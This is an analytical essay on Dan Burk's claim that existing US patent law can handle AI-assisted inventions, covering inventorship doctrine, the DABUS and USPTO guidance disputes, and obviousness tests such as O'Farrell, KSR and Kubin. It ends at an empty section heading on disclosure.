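# Dan L. Burk's "AI Patents and the Self-Assembling Machine": can existing patent law handle inventions made with AI?

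## What did Burk argue, and against whom?

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Legal scholars disagree about whether the rules for granting and enforcing patents, which were developed around human inventors, can handle inventions that people make using artificial intelligence. Dan L. Burk (2021), in *AI Patents and the Self-Assembling Machine*, argued that they can, without much trouble. In his view, machine learning strains American patent law far less than genetic engineering did in the 1980s, and courts and the Patent Office can reuse many of the answers they worked out then. He did find one gap that predates AI. Patent law has no developed theory of causation, so judges have no settled way to decide how far back along a chain of events to look for the person responsible.

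Burk writes that he is "fully convinced" that AI poses profound challenges for law and social policy in general. He denies only that those challenges lie in intellectual property, and patent law in particular, and he accepts that the courts may need to make small adjustments.

Burk trained in biology before law, taking degrees in microbiology (1985) and in molecular biology and biochemistry (1987). He has taught at the University of California, Irvine, since 2008. In 1991 he published an article on how to fit biotechnology into patent law. In 2003 he and Mark Lemley wrote *Policy Levers in Patent Law*, on the flexible doctrines that let judges adjust one patent statute to very different industries. Given this background, he was likely to compare AI to biology where others compared it to robots. That is no objection to his analogy, but it is a reason to check it against the cases.

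The essay appeared in volume 105 of *Minnesota Law Review Headnotes*, the review's companion for shorter pieces, and Burk also published it as a chapter of *The Future of Intellectual Property* (Edward Elgar, 2021). The self-assembling machines of the title are living things. Burk counts crops and livestock, which farmers have bred for millennia, among the oldest human technologies. Nobody calls viruses inventors, even though they also assemble themselves and even change their own assembly instructions.

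### What a patent gives and demands

Under a patent, the state grants exclusive rights, generally for twenty years from the filing date, and in return the applicant publishes how the invention works. Burk thinks patents restrain both commerce and later innovation, and he sees little evidence that they reliably deliver the promised benefits in every industry. He argues that patent law can accommodate AI, but he doesn't argue that the world needs more patents.

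A patent's claims are the numbered sentences that define what other people may not make, use or sell. Anyone who does one of those things without permission infringes the patent.

Before granting a claim, an examiner compares it with the prior art, which is whatever the public already knew when the applicant filed. The claimed invention must be new, and it must not have been obvious from the prior art to the skilled person, a hypothetical worker with ordinary ability in the field. (American lawyers say PHOSITA, for "person having ordinary skill in the art".) To meet the enablement requirement, the applicant must also describe the invention well enough for the skilled person to make and use it without undue experimentation.

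American law also identifies inventors by conception, the forming in someone's mind of a definite and complete idea of the invention. Reduction to practice normally follows, and means either making the invention so that it works or filing an application that teaches others to make it. A person who does only that work is not an inventor. Sometimes nobody could have pictured the invention in advance, as with an unexpected molecule in a flask. Courts then apply a rule of simultaneous conception and reduction to practice, under which a person conceives the invention when they recognise what is already there.

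In the general law of responsibility, a proximate cause is a cause close enough to a result for the law to hold someone responsible for it. A farmer is plainly a proximate cause of a plant grown from a seed the farmer planted, but perhaps not of one grown from a seed the wind carried into the field.

### The writers Burk opposes

Burk complains about literature predicting that AI will "upend the patent system" or end innovation as we know it, and he cites three articles as examples in a footnote.

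Ryan Abbott, in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), argued that once researchers routinely use inventive machines, the skilled person should become a person using such a machine, or the machine itself, and that eventually every invention will look obvious. Tabrez Ebrahim, in *Data-Centric Technologies* (2019), found that AI disrupts inventorship, obviousness and enablement because each test presupposes a human being. Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Xiaoqiong (Jackie) Liu had gone further in 2018, arguing that AI systems invent independently of humans, so it makes no sense to look for a human inventor. They would grant no patents on such inventions and would leave companies to rely on licences, technical controls and being first to market.

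Burk argues that much of this writing shares a "magical worldview". He takes the phrase from Elish and Boyd's *Situating Methods in the Magic of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which criticised blind faith in data-driven technology and sought to free the study of machine learning from cycles of hype and fear. Part of their complaint, as the anthropology magazine Sapiens summarises it, is that talk of magic hides the labour, knowledge and physical resources that go into an AI system. Burk applies this point to patent law. People design the system, train it and keep it running, and a lawyer who forgets them will see a machine acting alone and start asking whether it is an inventor.

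The charge fits Yanisky-Ravid and Liu reasonably well, since their proposal depends on the claim that no human is behind the invention. It fits Ebrahim badly, because he says that algorithms "do not think in the cognitive sense of humans" and accepts that some AI inventions fit existing doctrine easily. His worry is about wording, specifically whether "conception" can cover anything except a human mental act, and what "one skilled in the art" means when the work needs a particular data set. Burk thinks this worry is overblown, but it doesn't depend on treating AI as magical.

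Abbott's position falls somewhere in between. His argument depends on machines innovating rather than merely assisting, and he predicts the end of patents "at least as they are now", not the end of innovation. The patent-law blog Written Description (2018) reported that he would even welcome a world in which ordinary computers could easily reproduce every invention, because nobody would need patents as an incentive. Burk says much the same about such a world, but the two disagree about whether AI is bringing it about.

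### Emergent outputs and the hybridoma

Burk traces these disputes to a single idea, that AI systems produce "emergent" results. A result is emergent if the human users of the machine or organism that produced it did not and could not foresee it. Many commentators conclude that the machine is autonomous, because if nobody programmed or expected the result, the machine must in some sense have created it.

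Burk rejects the inference and adds that it would hardly matter even if it were sound. Chemists and biologists have worked with emergent outputs for decades. They start a reaction or mutate a batch of cells and get valuable results that no one designed. Often they do this precisely to get something unforeseen. His main example is the hybridoma, a cell made by fusing an antibody-producing cell with a cancer cell so that it makes one antibody indefinitely.

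Georges Köhler and César Milstein described the technique in 1975, and the Nobel Assembly (1984) gave them a share of that year's medicine prize for it. The technique solved a supply problem. Antibodies are proteins that bind to foreign substances, and an antibody that binds to one chosen target is very useful in diagnosis and research. But blood serum contains a mixture of antibodies, and the white blood cells that make them, called lymphocytes, soon die outside the body. Myeloma cells, which come from a tumour of the immune system, can keep dividing in a dish without limit.

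The Federal Circuit's *In re Wands* (1988), a decision of the appeals court that hears American patent cases, sets out the procedure:

1. Researchers inject a mouse with the target, for instance a protein from the surface of the hepatitis B virus. Lymphocytes that happen to make a matching antibody multiply.
2. They remove the spleen, separate out the lymphocytes, mix these with myeloma cells and treat the mixture so that a few of the cells fuse.
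3. They grow everything in a medium that kills unfused cells of both kinds. Only the hybrids survive.
4. They put single hybrid cells into separate chambers and let each one grow into a colony, or clone, whose members all make the same antibody.
5. They test each clone's antibody against the target and throw away the clones that fail, often screening hundreds at a time.

So a person chooses the target from the start, but nobody can predict which particular antibody will result. Each lymphocyte makes only one kind of antibody, and an animal can make millions of kinds. Several may bind to the same protein, at different spots and with different strengths, and chance determines which lymphocytes fuse with a myeloma cell and survive. The researcher therefore has to make many hybrids and check what they produce.

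According to Burk, this unpredictability "was never considered an impediment to patenting". People skilled in the field could recognise a good antibody once they had one, and whoever recognised it counted as its inventor. He sees no reason to treat a molecule from a machine-learning system differently.

Burk anticipates the objection that AI differs from earlier automation such as robots. A welding robot in a car factory also seems to work alone, and no one thinks it invented the car, but it does only what its programmers specified, whereas an AI system for drug design may propose a structure that no one had in mind. Burk answers that the same was true of the hybridoma. Its users did not foresee the specific antibody it would produce, but they intended to get an antibody of a certain sort and set up the process for that purpose. By this reasoning, a machine that people build to produce results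 they don't foresee is still their tool.

This is a persuasive account of who did the inventing, but "never" is too strong as history, as *Wands*, a case Burk cites, shows. Jack Wands and his co-inventors claimed a test for hepatitis B that used any IgM antibody that bound the viral protein tightly enough. The Patent Office refused the claims for lack of enablement because it considered producing such antibodies unpredictable and unreliable. The inventors had run ten fusion experiments before they filed. Four produced no hybridomas, which the inventors blamed on inexperience. The other six yielded 143 hybridomas with strongly binding antibodies. The inventors fully analysed only nine of these, four of which met the claim, and froze the rest.

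The Patent Office's appeal board calculated a success rate of 2.8 percent, because only four of the inventors' 143 cell lines had been shown to succeed. Wands counted only the nine cell lines that had been tested, which gave a rate of 44 percent. The Federal Circuit agreed with Wands, calling it "strained and unduly harsh" to count untested cell lines as failures. So unpredictability did block this patent until the court reversed the board. The inventors won because a competent laboratory that followed the published steps could expect to end up with a suitable antibody, even though no single fusion was dependable.

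That same dependability could defeat a patent application. In *Ex parte Erlich* (1992), the applicants claimed antibodies against a human interferon, a protein with antiviral uses, and the specific hybridomas they had made. They argued that no one could have predicted those particular cells before doing the work. The Board of Patent Appeals and Interferences rejected the claims as obvious. It reasoned that by 1980 researchers had used the Köhler and Milstein method successfully on many targets, and that a skilled person would have expected a range of antibodies of varying strength. To patent specific ones, the applicants needed to show an unexpected improvement, and they had not.

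The hybridoma cases therefore support Burk's central point that an unforeseen result can have a human inventor and a valid patent. They offer less support for the idea that unpredictability alone is enough to get a patent. If AI-assisted search becomes as routine as cell fusion was by 1980, its users may have their claims rejected, as Erlich did, more often than upheld, as Wands did.

### The premise about AI

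Burk's calm also has a technical basis. He writes that what people call AI is almost entirely machine learning, and that even "learning" is a metaphor. The systems are statistical optimisers that generate a model, then repeatedly test it against a very large set of data and adjust the fit until it meets a specified criterion. He grants that they are impressive at problems that suit predictive modelling, including the design of devices and molecules, but denies that they are intelligent in any robust sense. In 2021 he saw "no serious prospect" of machines with the general cognitive abilities of humans, or even of animals.

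Burk's description of how AI works has held up better than his forecast. Developers still train these systems by statistical optimisation, but by late 2026 general-purpose models can do research-level work in mathematics and physics, well beyond the predictive modelling Burk had in mind.

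## Who is the inventor of something an AI system produced?

Inventorship is the favourite topic of people who write about AI and patents, and Burk thinks American law already has a clear test for who counts as an inventor. The reason is partly historical. Most countries have long given the patent to whoever filed first, so their courts seldom had to decide who invented what. The United States gave it to whoever invented first, so its judges had to define invention. Congress moved to a first-to-file system in 2011, but the old definitions are still in force.

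Conception is central to inventorship, and a court in *Townsend v. Smith* (1929) placed it "in the mind of the inventor". A machine has no mind, so it cannot conceive anything and cannot be an inventor. On a strict reading, then, nobody invented a molecule that a machine produced by itself. The molecule came about through physical circumstance, and nobody can patent it.

Burk could accept that. Machines don't respond to money, and he suspects the same may be true of people whose actions are far removed from what the machine produces. If a patent would not have encouraged anyone to produce the molecule, the public may as well have it for free.

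Burk doesn't think courts need to take that approach, though, because American patent law has never required effort or foresight from inventors. A person who stumbles on an invention gets the same rights as one who planned it for years. Judges reconcile this with the conception test through the rule of simultaneous conception and reduction to practice.

### Conceiving something that already exists

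The patent scholar Sean Seymore, writing in the *Washington University Law Review* in 2025, gives an example. A chemist adds iron chloride to a colourless liquid, expecting a known, colourless product, but a bright orange powder settles at the bottom of the flask. The chemist purifies it that day and identifies it the next day as a new and unusually stable compound. Under current law, the chemist did not invent the compound on the first day, even though it was already in the flask, because the chemist did not know what it was. Conception and reduction to practice both happened on the second day, when the chemist identified it. Nylon, Teflon and SuperGlue were also discovered by accident in laboratories, and all were patented.

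Burk relies on *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), in which the claim covered a purified DNA sequence coding for a protein. The Federal Circuit held that conception did not occur until someone had isolated and characterised the DNA. The court later explained that a person who can define a product only by what it does has not yet conceived it. Otherwise people would file patents on their research plans. For a chemical compound, the person must know the structure and have a workable way of making it. Noticing that something interesting has turned up is therefore not enough to "recognise" an invention.

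Burk applies the same rule to AI outputs as to hybridoma antibodies. He states it more strongly near the end of the essay, where he writes that recognition by a human "will always yield an 'inventor'", however remote the machine becomes from the people who set it going. The quotation marks around "inventor" are his, and he concedes that the answer may not be fully satisfying. He can say "always" because patent law has never required an inventor to be the physical cause of the invention, and applicants regularly patent devices that nobody has built.

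Burk's use of the rule on simultaneous conception raises two difficulties. First, many disputes over simultaneous conception were about dates. Seymore imagines an inventor who makes a material by accident on 30 May and identifies it on 2 June, while a journal describes the same material on 1 June. Under the old system, the article would have prevented a patent because conception came a day too late. Everyone in that dispute agrees who the inventor was. Burk reasonably extends the rule to decide who invented something when a machine supplied the structure. Second, a person who only reads a result off a screen closely resembles the person Burk himself doubted a patent would motivate.

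### Thaler v. Vidal

Shortly before Burk wrote, patent offices in Europe, Britain and the United States refused a set of applications on which Stephen Thaler had named an AI system as the inventor. Thaler called the system DABUS, short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. Burk described the applications as "bordering on publicity stunts". Ryan Abbott, whose prediction about obviousness Burk disputes, joined Thaler in bringing lawsuits over such applications around the world.

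Thaler lost the American case, *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), in the Federal Circuit. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in statutes ordinarily means a human being, and the judges found nothing in the Act to suggest that Congress meant anything else. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. In *Causation and Conception in American Inventorship*, Burk (2023) called the idea of a machine inventor "bizarre and counterproductive".

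The judges reached the same result as Burk, but they relied on the meaning of a word rather than on his argument that machines lack minds. Thaler believes DABUS is sentient, according to *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors* (Blaszczyk, 2024), and the court's reasoning applies whether or not he is right. So this part of Burk's conclusion holds even if his view of machine cognition becomes outdated.

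But the case did not test Burk's claim that the human who recognises the output is the inventor. Thaler maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception, so he was not seeking a patent as the person who recognised what DABUS had made. The judges also said they were not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with AI assistance. According to R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know*, Germany's Federal Patent Court let Thaler appear as the inventor "who prompted" DABUS, and a Swiss court indicated in June 2025 that applicants may name a person who shaped the AI's processing and recognised the output as patentable.

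### Two sets of guidance

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) then had to tell its examiners how to treat human inventors who use AI. Its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) adopts a test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), which courts use to decide which members of a team are joint inventors. Each person must contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention. The contribution must not be insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what was already known. The USPTO applied this test even to a person working alone with an AI system.

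The officials wrote that a person who "merely recognizes and appreciates" an AI output as an invention "is not necessarily an inventor", particularly when its properties and usefulness would be apparent to the skilled person. This is hard to reconcile with Burk's "always". Abbott had made a similar point in response to the Office's 2019 request for comments, saying that recognising the inventive nature of an output may make someone an inventor in some instances but not all.

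But the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The same paragraph of the guidance allows that a person who runs a successful experiment on an AI output may have contributed enough to be an inventor, even if they could not have conceived the invention before the experiment worked. This is the doctrine of simultaneous conception and reduction to practice. The officials pointed to *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), in which a scientist found relevant sequences with an automated database search, then showed by experiment which tumours carried the protein. The Federal Circuit counted him as a joint inventor. So the Office kept the doctrine for people who test an AI output, but was reluctant to extend it to people who only read it.

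The officials supported that reluctance by citing *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), where the Federal Circuit held that taking someone else's invention and appreciating it is not conception. A defender of Burk could fairly reply that in *Solvay* someone else had already made the invention, whereas after *Thaler* an AI system cannot count as that other inventor.

In November 2025 the USPTO withdrew its earlier guidance in full. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the *Pannu* test only to disputes among humans. It describes AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors", comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases, even when they generate ideas. Burk had made the same point four years earlier. A person who uses AI without human collaborators must now meet the ordinary conception test, which requires knowing every element of the claim so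 clearly that making the invention would take only ordinary skill, without extensive research or experimentation.

The Office does not say whether a person can pass that test by recognising an output. Someone who has studied a structure on a screen can describe it as precisely as someone who thought it up, which favours Burk. But conception is the *formation* of an idea in a mind, and an examiner could reasonably think that this idea formed in the machine and reached the mind afterwards. The Patent Act also gives Burk some support, because it defines an inventor as the individual who "invented or discovered" the subject matter, and in ordinary English a person who finds a good molecule among a model's outputs has discovered it. However, the plant patent statute uses almost the same phrase, and the Federal Circuit still requires the inventor to have both noticed the plant and contributed to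 its creation.

### Who invented DN1?

DN1 is an antibiotic compound that Aarti Krishnan and colleagues reported in the journal *Cell* in 2025. They used generative deep-learning models, which propose new structures, without supplying any chemical fragments as a starting point. The models produced nearly 30 million candidates. After these were filtered by criteria set in advance, 22 compounds went forward for synthesis and testing. DN1 was potent against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes many skin and blood infections. None of the researchers knew DN1's structure before the software generated it.

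Under Burk's rule, DN1 has a human inventor. The researchers' goal and filters don't amount to conception, because *Amgen* rules out defining a compound by what it is supposed to do. But once DN1's structure was known and tests had shown what it was good for, someone on the team understood its nature and use.

Under Burk's rule, someone in the laboratory is the inventor of DN1, but the rule doesn't settle which member of the team. If conception required the test result, the inventor is whoever first understood that result. But in *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), a case about the HIV drug AZT, the Federal Circuit held that inventors can have a complete conception while still unsure whether the drug will work, and that the government scientists who later confirmed AZT's antiviral activity were not co-inventors. By that logic, the inventor of DN1 might be whoever picked it out as a likely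 antibiotic before the test, if a person made that choice.

The 2024 guidance would probably have given the same result, since the researchers made the compound and ran successful experiments on it. The two approaches give different results when software also takes over the testing loop. In 2026 Tencent reported a system called Ontology Reinforcement Iteration, which proposes enzyme sequences and uses test results to refine its next proposals. It produced an enzyme that still worked at about 85 degrees Celsius. Suppose a person's only part in such a project was to read a final report that a certain sequence is stable at that temperature. Burk would call that person an inventor, but they very likely wouldn't qualify under the 2024 guidance, because the report makes the properties apparent to anyone in the field.

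### The case against Burk

Wu (2023), in *Bridging the AI Inventorship Gap*, a note in the *Fordham Law Review*, argues that existing doctrine does not cover AI-generated inventions. Wu examines simultaneous conception and a related doctrine that favours the first person to recognise and appreciate an invention, and concludes that neither readily applies. This leaves an "inventorship gap", in which the machine that made the invention cannot legally be its inventor and no human qualifies either. DN1 could then have no legal inventor, so nobody could patent it. Wu wants Congress to adapt copyright's work-for-hire rule, under which an employer can count as the author of what employees create, so that the person using the AI would be the legal inventor.

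Even writers who accept the doctrine of simultaneous conception disagree about who it makes the inventor. Igbokwe's *Human to machine innovation* (2024) proposes using it to name the programmer or owner of the AI system. This is difficult to reconcile with *Amgen*, because a person who cannot describe a compound has not conceived it, and the owner of a model may never have seen DN1. Still, if careful readers can conclude from the same doctrine that the inventor is the user, the owner or nobody, the doctrine answers the question less readily than Burk suggests.

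Seymore makes a deeper criticism, calling simultaneous conception a "fictitious exception" that lets judges pretend an accidental discovery followed the official sequence, in which the idea comes before the object. He would stop treating conception as essential. The presumed inventor would be the person who physically makes the new thing or describes it well enough for others to make it, even if that person didn't recognise what they had. Someone could rebut the presumption by showing that the maker was only following another person's instructions or took the idea from its true creator.

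For DN1, this points to the chemists who synthesised it. It also creates a new puzzle, because the chemists got the structure from something other than a person. Still, Seymore's article supports Burk's description of present law. Seymore thinks judges are indulging in a fiction, but he doesn't doubt that they apply it, and people have been getting patents on lucky accidents for decades.

Some patent practitioners argue that the researchers' conception of DN1 was incomplete, so the patent names the wrong inventors. This argument has worse consequences for patent owners, because nobody can correct the error when the law does not allow the software to be added as an inventor. They reason that a human colleague who had proposed DN1's structure would be an inventor, probably the main one. Before the models ran, the researchers had only a goal, a new molecule that would kill *S. aureus* and pass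 certain filters, and courts have repeatedly said that a goal is not a conception. In the practitioners' view, the software supplied the missing part, and the people who then tested the molecule look a lot like the government scientists in the AZT case, who confirmed an idea that was already complete.

The last step relies on the Federal Circuit's *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026). Fortress Iron had left a Chinese co-inventor off its deck railing patents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inventorship Issue Dooms Railing Patents at Federal Circuit* (2026). Owners can correct such a mistake only after the missing inventor receives notice and a chance to be heard, and the company could not find him. According to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries April 8, 2026* (2026), the judges reasoned that a patent must name all of the invention's inventors. If the list is wrong and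 the owner cannot lawfully correct it, the patent is invalid.

*Fortress Iron* gives a challenger weaker support than it first appears. The court relied on the statutory definition of an inventor, which the judges in *Thaler* had read as covering only humans. If an AI system cannot be an inventor, a patent that lists every human contributor has a correct list even if it omits the AI. A challenger would do better to argue that no human conceived the claimed invention. That argument doesn't depend on *Fortress Iron*, but a court would have to hold that the researchers never conceived DN1, even after they had its structure and knew what it did.

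Two older decisions suggest that such a holding would be hard to get. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), MacMillan screened compounds and was the first to confirm that a particular structure was active, but he lost because Moffett had already conceived the structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), no one had previously conceived the active compound, and the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the Patent Office's internal tribunal, held that the researcher who identified the active structure among several was its inventor. The same kind of laboratory work therefore counted as confirmation or as conception depending on whether another person had already conceived the compound, and no other person had done so with DN1. *Bergendahl* is the closest precedent and favours Burk, although a board decision about human researchers does not settle the matter for the Federal Circuit.

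Much now depends on how judges see a model's output. If they treat it as a fact that the researchers came across, like the orange powder in the flask, the first person to understand it is the inventor. If they treat it as an idea that someone else had and passed on, the human's position resembles MacMillan's. *Thaler* makes the first view easier to hold, because the law does not recognise the machine as someone who could have had the idea.

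No court had chosen between them by mid-November 2026. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026) summarised an alert in which the law firm Nixon Peabody noted that the 2025 guidance does not bind the courts and that judges had not yet commented on it. The firm expects defendants in patent suits to argue often that an invention had no human inventor. It also reads *Fortress Iron* broadly, warning that a single claim without a human inventor could act as a "poison pill" and invalidate the whole patent.

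The firm advises keeping records of what the people did. If someone gives the AI genetic data from particular cancer patients and asks for genes that meet stated conditions, the firm considers that prompt good evidence of human conception. If the prompt is as broad as "find possible therapies", the firm would want proof that people did further creative selection or testing. This standard is close to the one the Patent Office set in 2024 and has since withdrawn, and it is stricter than Burk's.

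## Does AI make its results obvious, and can an opaque system be disclosed?

An AI-assisted invention with a proper human inventor can still be unpatentable because it was obvious or because the applicant did not explain it well enough to meet the enablement requirement. Jones Day's *USPTO Announces Request for Comments* (2024) notes that the skilled person is the benchmark for both obviousness and enablement. If the skilled person has better tools, more inventions look obvious, but that person can also fill bigger gaps in a patent's explanation, so the applicant can write less.

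The trade-off may not be exact. Burk and Mark Lemley observed in *Is Patent Law Technology Specific?* that courts describe the skilled person differently in obviousness and enablement cases. In enablement cases, any problem-solving by the skilled person consists of searching the prior art for what the inventor left out. A judge could therefore accept that an ordinary chemist uses AI to look up a missing step without accepting that the same chemist uses it to invent.

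### Abbott's rising bar

Judges set the level of ordinary skill by considering factors such as the education of workers in the field, the sophistication of the technology and the speed of innovation. Abbott would add the technologies those workers use. His larger proposal is to treat the machine itself as the skilled person once "inventive machines" become the standard way to do research in a field. An inventive machine is one whose contribution would qualify a human as an inventor if a human had made it. Abbott argues that patents restrict competition, and that the public gets little in return if average workers can patent whatever their usual software produces.

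Abbott illustrates this with an old lawsuit between Mobil and Amoco over catalysts for refining petroleum. The court defined the skilled person as someone with a master's degree in chemistry or chemical engineering and two or three years' experience. Abbott first imagines that person with a computer that stores details of every known catalyst and can test variations on a design. A catalyst already used to make ammonia, with one minor change, might then be obvious for refining oil. He then imagines researchers entering the properties they want and the system designing the catalyst. A court could then ask whether the standard machines would reproduce the patented design from public data, given perhaps a day of computing. If several systems were common, he would prefer to refuse the patent only when the design was obvious to all of them.

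Abbott would also widen the prior art used to judge obviousness. At present a document counts only if it comes from the inventor's field or bears on the inventor's problem, because no human can read everything, but a machine nearly can. Perritt (2026) adds that current AI systems already analyse obviousness at close to a patent examiner's level, and suggests that the skilled-person standard may need rethinking. However, Perritt's evidence is about judging inventions, which is easier than making them because the examiner starts with the finished invention.

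Abbott's reform may not change much, because few decisions seem to depend on how skilled the hypothetical person is, as a reply to him on the blog Written Description pointed out. Judges argue far more about what "obvious" means.

### Burk's replies

Burk begins by accepting the prediction for the sake of argument. As he understands it, the obviousness rule matches reward to risk, so the less certain a line of research is, the more likely its results are to merit a patent. He and Abbott mostly agree that society could drop patents if AI guaranteed technical success. But this reply covers only the point at which success is guaranteed. Courts have to decide cases in the long period before then, when AI has made some of a field's work nearly certain and left the rest as risky as ever.

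Burk then denies that AI is taking us there. Machine-learning systems find what people design them to find, within limits people set, and they produce so much output that someone has to pick out the interesting results. He compares the systems to Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, which holds every possible book and is useless without a reader who can find the few that make sense. He adds that in drug research, generating new molecules is already trivial, and the uncertainty lies in choosing which ones to develop.

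Selection need not stay entirely in human hands, though. Tencent's enzyme system, for example, uses test results to refine its own next proposals.

It isn't clear how much this matters legally. Under section 103 of the Patent Act, how an invention was made cannot by itself defeat the patent, so an AI's choice of candidate is no more disqualifying than a lucky accident. But it would count against the applicant if everyone in the field had a tool that would make the same choice.

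Burk's position depends on his reply that the test has always been whether an ordinary worker would have found the particular solution in the claim, not whether that worker would expect to find *some* solution. Using AI to look for an answer may become common sense, but the answer can still be surprising.

### When is an invention "obvious to try"?

Burk relies on a distinction from the Federal Circuit's *In re O'Farrell* (1988). The inventors claimed a method of making a chosen protein in bacteria by attaching a foreign gene to a bacterial gene that researchers could switch on. Two of them had already published a paper describing most of the method. They had attached a frog gene that does not normally code for protein, saw signs that the bacteria were translating it anyway, and suggested trying a gene that does code for one. The inventors filed for a patent more than a year after the paper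 was published and argued that it had been merely an invitation to try.

The judges replied that every obvious invention is also, in a sense, obvious to try. They identified two situations in which an invention can be obvious to try and still deserve a patent:

- Researchers would have had to vary everything, or test numerous possibilities, with no indication in the prior art of which was likely to work.
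- Researchers would have been exploring a promising new field in which the prior art gave only general guidance.

Neither described O'Farrell's case, because the paper contained a detailed method, the suggested change and evidence that the change would work. The court ruled against the inventors, holding that obviousness requires only a reasonable expectation of success, not certainty.

In later cases the Federal Circuit treated "obvious to try" as almost irrelevant, until the U.S. Supreme Court corrected it in *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex Inc.* (2007). The patent covered an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor mounted on a fixed pivot. Pedal sensors and adjustable pedals with fixed pivots already existed. Carmakers were moving to computer-controlled throttles, and designers knew from an earlier patent to keep the sensor's wires still. The justices held the combination obvious.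 They reasoned that when there is pressure to solve a problem and "a finite number of identified, predictable solutions", a skilled person has good reason to try them, and success is probably the product of ordinary skill. They also described the skilled person as someone of ordinary creativity, "not an automaton".

Burk thinks the first *O'Farrell* situation "literally describes" how machine learning works, since the system tries huge numbers of possibilities without being told which will succeed. That description fits a blind search well but a trained model less well, because training steers the model towards the likelier candidates.

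The Federal Circuit's *In re Kubin* (2009) is the harder test for Burk, whose discussion of obviousness mentions it only in footnotes. Marek Kubin and Raymond Goodwin claimed DNA coding for NAIL, a protein on the surface of natural killer cells, which attack tumours and viruses. An earlier patent by a researcher named Valiante had disclosed the same protein under another name, along with an antibody that bound to it and a five-step protocol for isolating its gene. The patent referred readers to a standard cloning manual for details. But Valiante had not published the DNA sequence, and no one could have determined it from his patent alone.

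Kubin and Goodwin had a good argument under older precedent. In *In re Deuel* (1995), the court had held that a general method of isolating DNA was "essentially irrelevant" to whether the specific molecules were obvious. The *Kubin* judges wrote that *KSR* had discredited *Deuel* insofar as it barred courts from considering whether an invention was obvious to try. They found that Valiante's protocol would yield the claimed DNA for any person of ordinary skill. They therefore held the claim obvious and refused to make an exception for biotechnology as an "unpredictable" science. Vensko and Ferguson (2010) write in *Research Discoveries after Kubin* that the existence of a general method had become relevant to whether the molecule was obvious.

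Burk says the question is never "whether the method employed to obtain it was widely or routinely available". That is too strong after *Kubin*. The judges did ask about the particular DNA claimed, as he says they should, but they answered by looking at what a routine method would produce, and did not require that anyone could have foreseen the sequence. Earlier in the essay, Burk states the test more broadly, asking whether ordinary workers could have "foreseen, predicted, or routinely executed" the outcome, and "routinely executed" covers much of what Abbott wants.

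### A hypothetical: twenty laboratories and one design tool

Suppose twenty laboratories each want a protein that binds to a certain bacterial toxin, whose structure is public. All twenty give the same widely used AI tool the same simple request, and the next day one of them applies for a patent on its result, protein M.

If eighteen of the twenty got M, Burk and Abbott should both be inclined to call M obvious. As in *Kubin*, it doesn't matter that nobody could have stated the sequence in advance. The applicant's best remaining argument is that an ordinary worker had no reason to expect M to bind until someone tested it.

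Now suppose the tool gave twenty different proteins and all of them bind. Burk would say that M was one of many possibilities and that nothing pointed to it. The result of Abbott's reproducibility test depends on how much computing the court allows. If each independent run has a probability *p* of producing M, the probability of getting it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in a thousand, twenty runs have about a 2 percent chance of producing M, and a thousand runs have about a 63 percent chance. Abbott wants a limit on time and resources for this reason. Even with such a limit, a thousand runs that include M would not give anyone a reason to choose it over the other proteins.

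But Burk isn't necessarily right about this version. In *Ex parte Erlich*, the applicants lost even though no one could have predicted their specific antibodies. An examiner who followed *Erlich* would ask what M does that the other nineteen proteins don't. If it binds a hundred times more tightly, the applicant may have an unexpected result. If it is just one more binder, M could be unpatentable even though no other laboratory would have made it. Burk leaves out this possibility in his hybridoma comparison, where the question is whether "the one actually obtained" was obvious.

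A less dependable tool would make obviousness harder still to judge. If each design had an independent 10 percent chance of binding, a laboratory that tested twenty would have about an 88 percent chance of at least one success, even though any single design would probably fail. Real designs are not independent, and some targets are harder than others, but the example shows the difference Burk has in mind between expecting some success and expecting a particular one. That difference protects applicants only as long as courts ask whether a single candidate was likely to succeed. If laboratories routinely test twenty designs in a week, an examiner can say that the skilled person would have expected to find a binder among them.

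To actually run the experiment, the court would need a version of the tool from before the filing date, since a later one might have learned M from the patent itself. *Evaluating Generative Patent Language Models* (2022) suggests another measure, in which a high probability assigned by a patent-writing language model would indicate obviousness. But such a model estimates how likely a piece of patent text is, and unlikely text can describe an obvious invention. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) argues that whichever measure is used should arguably apply to human work too. If M counted as obvious, a chemist who reached it after five years of laboratory work would then lose the patent, as would a laboratory that used the tool.

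### The Patent Office's unanswered questions

In April 2024 the USPTO published its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence*. According to DWW's *US Patent and Trademark Office Requests Comments on Impact of AI*, the agency asked whether the "person" in the skilled-person test must be human, how the availability of AI affects that person's level of skill, and how the agency should determine which tools are in common use.

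No guidance on obviousness seems to have come of it. In April 2026 the USPTO's *Artificial intelligence resources*, a list of current guidance, covered inventorship, eligible subject matter and disclosure, but had nothing on AI and the skilled person. Officials have since described their practice less formally, according to Messinger's *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool*, an undated post for the law firm Vorys. They reportedly said that the Office's own generative AI tools must apply the conventional standard, and that they are watching the case law. So examiners can use AI to help decide whether an invention is obvious, but they don't assume that the skilled person has a wide-ranging AI tool. This favours Burk for now, but only by default, because nobody at the Office has explained why the conventional standard is right.

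### Describing a black box

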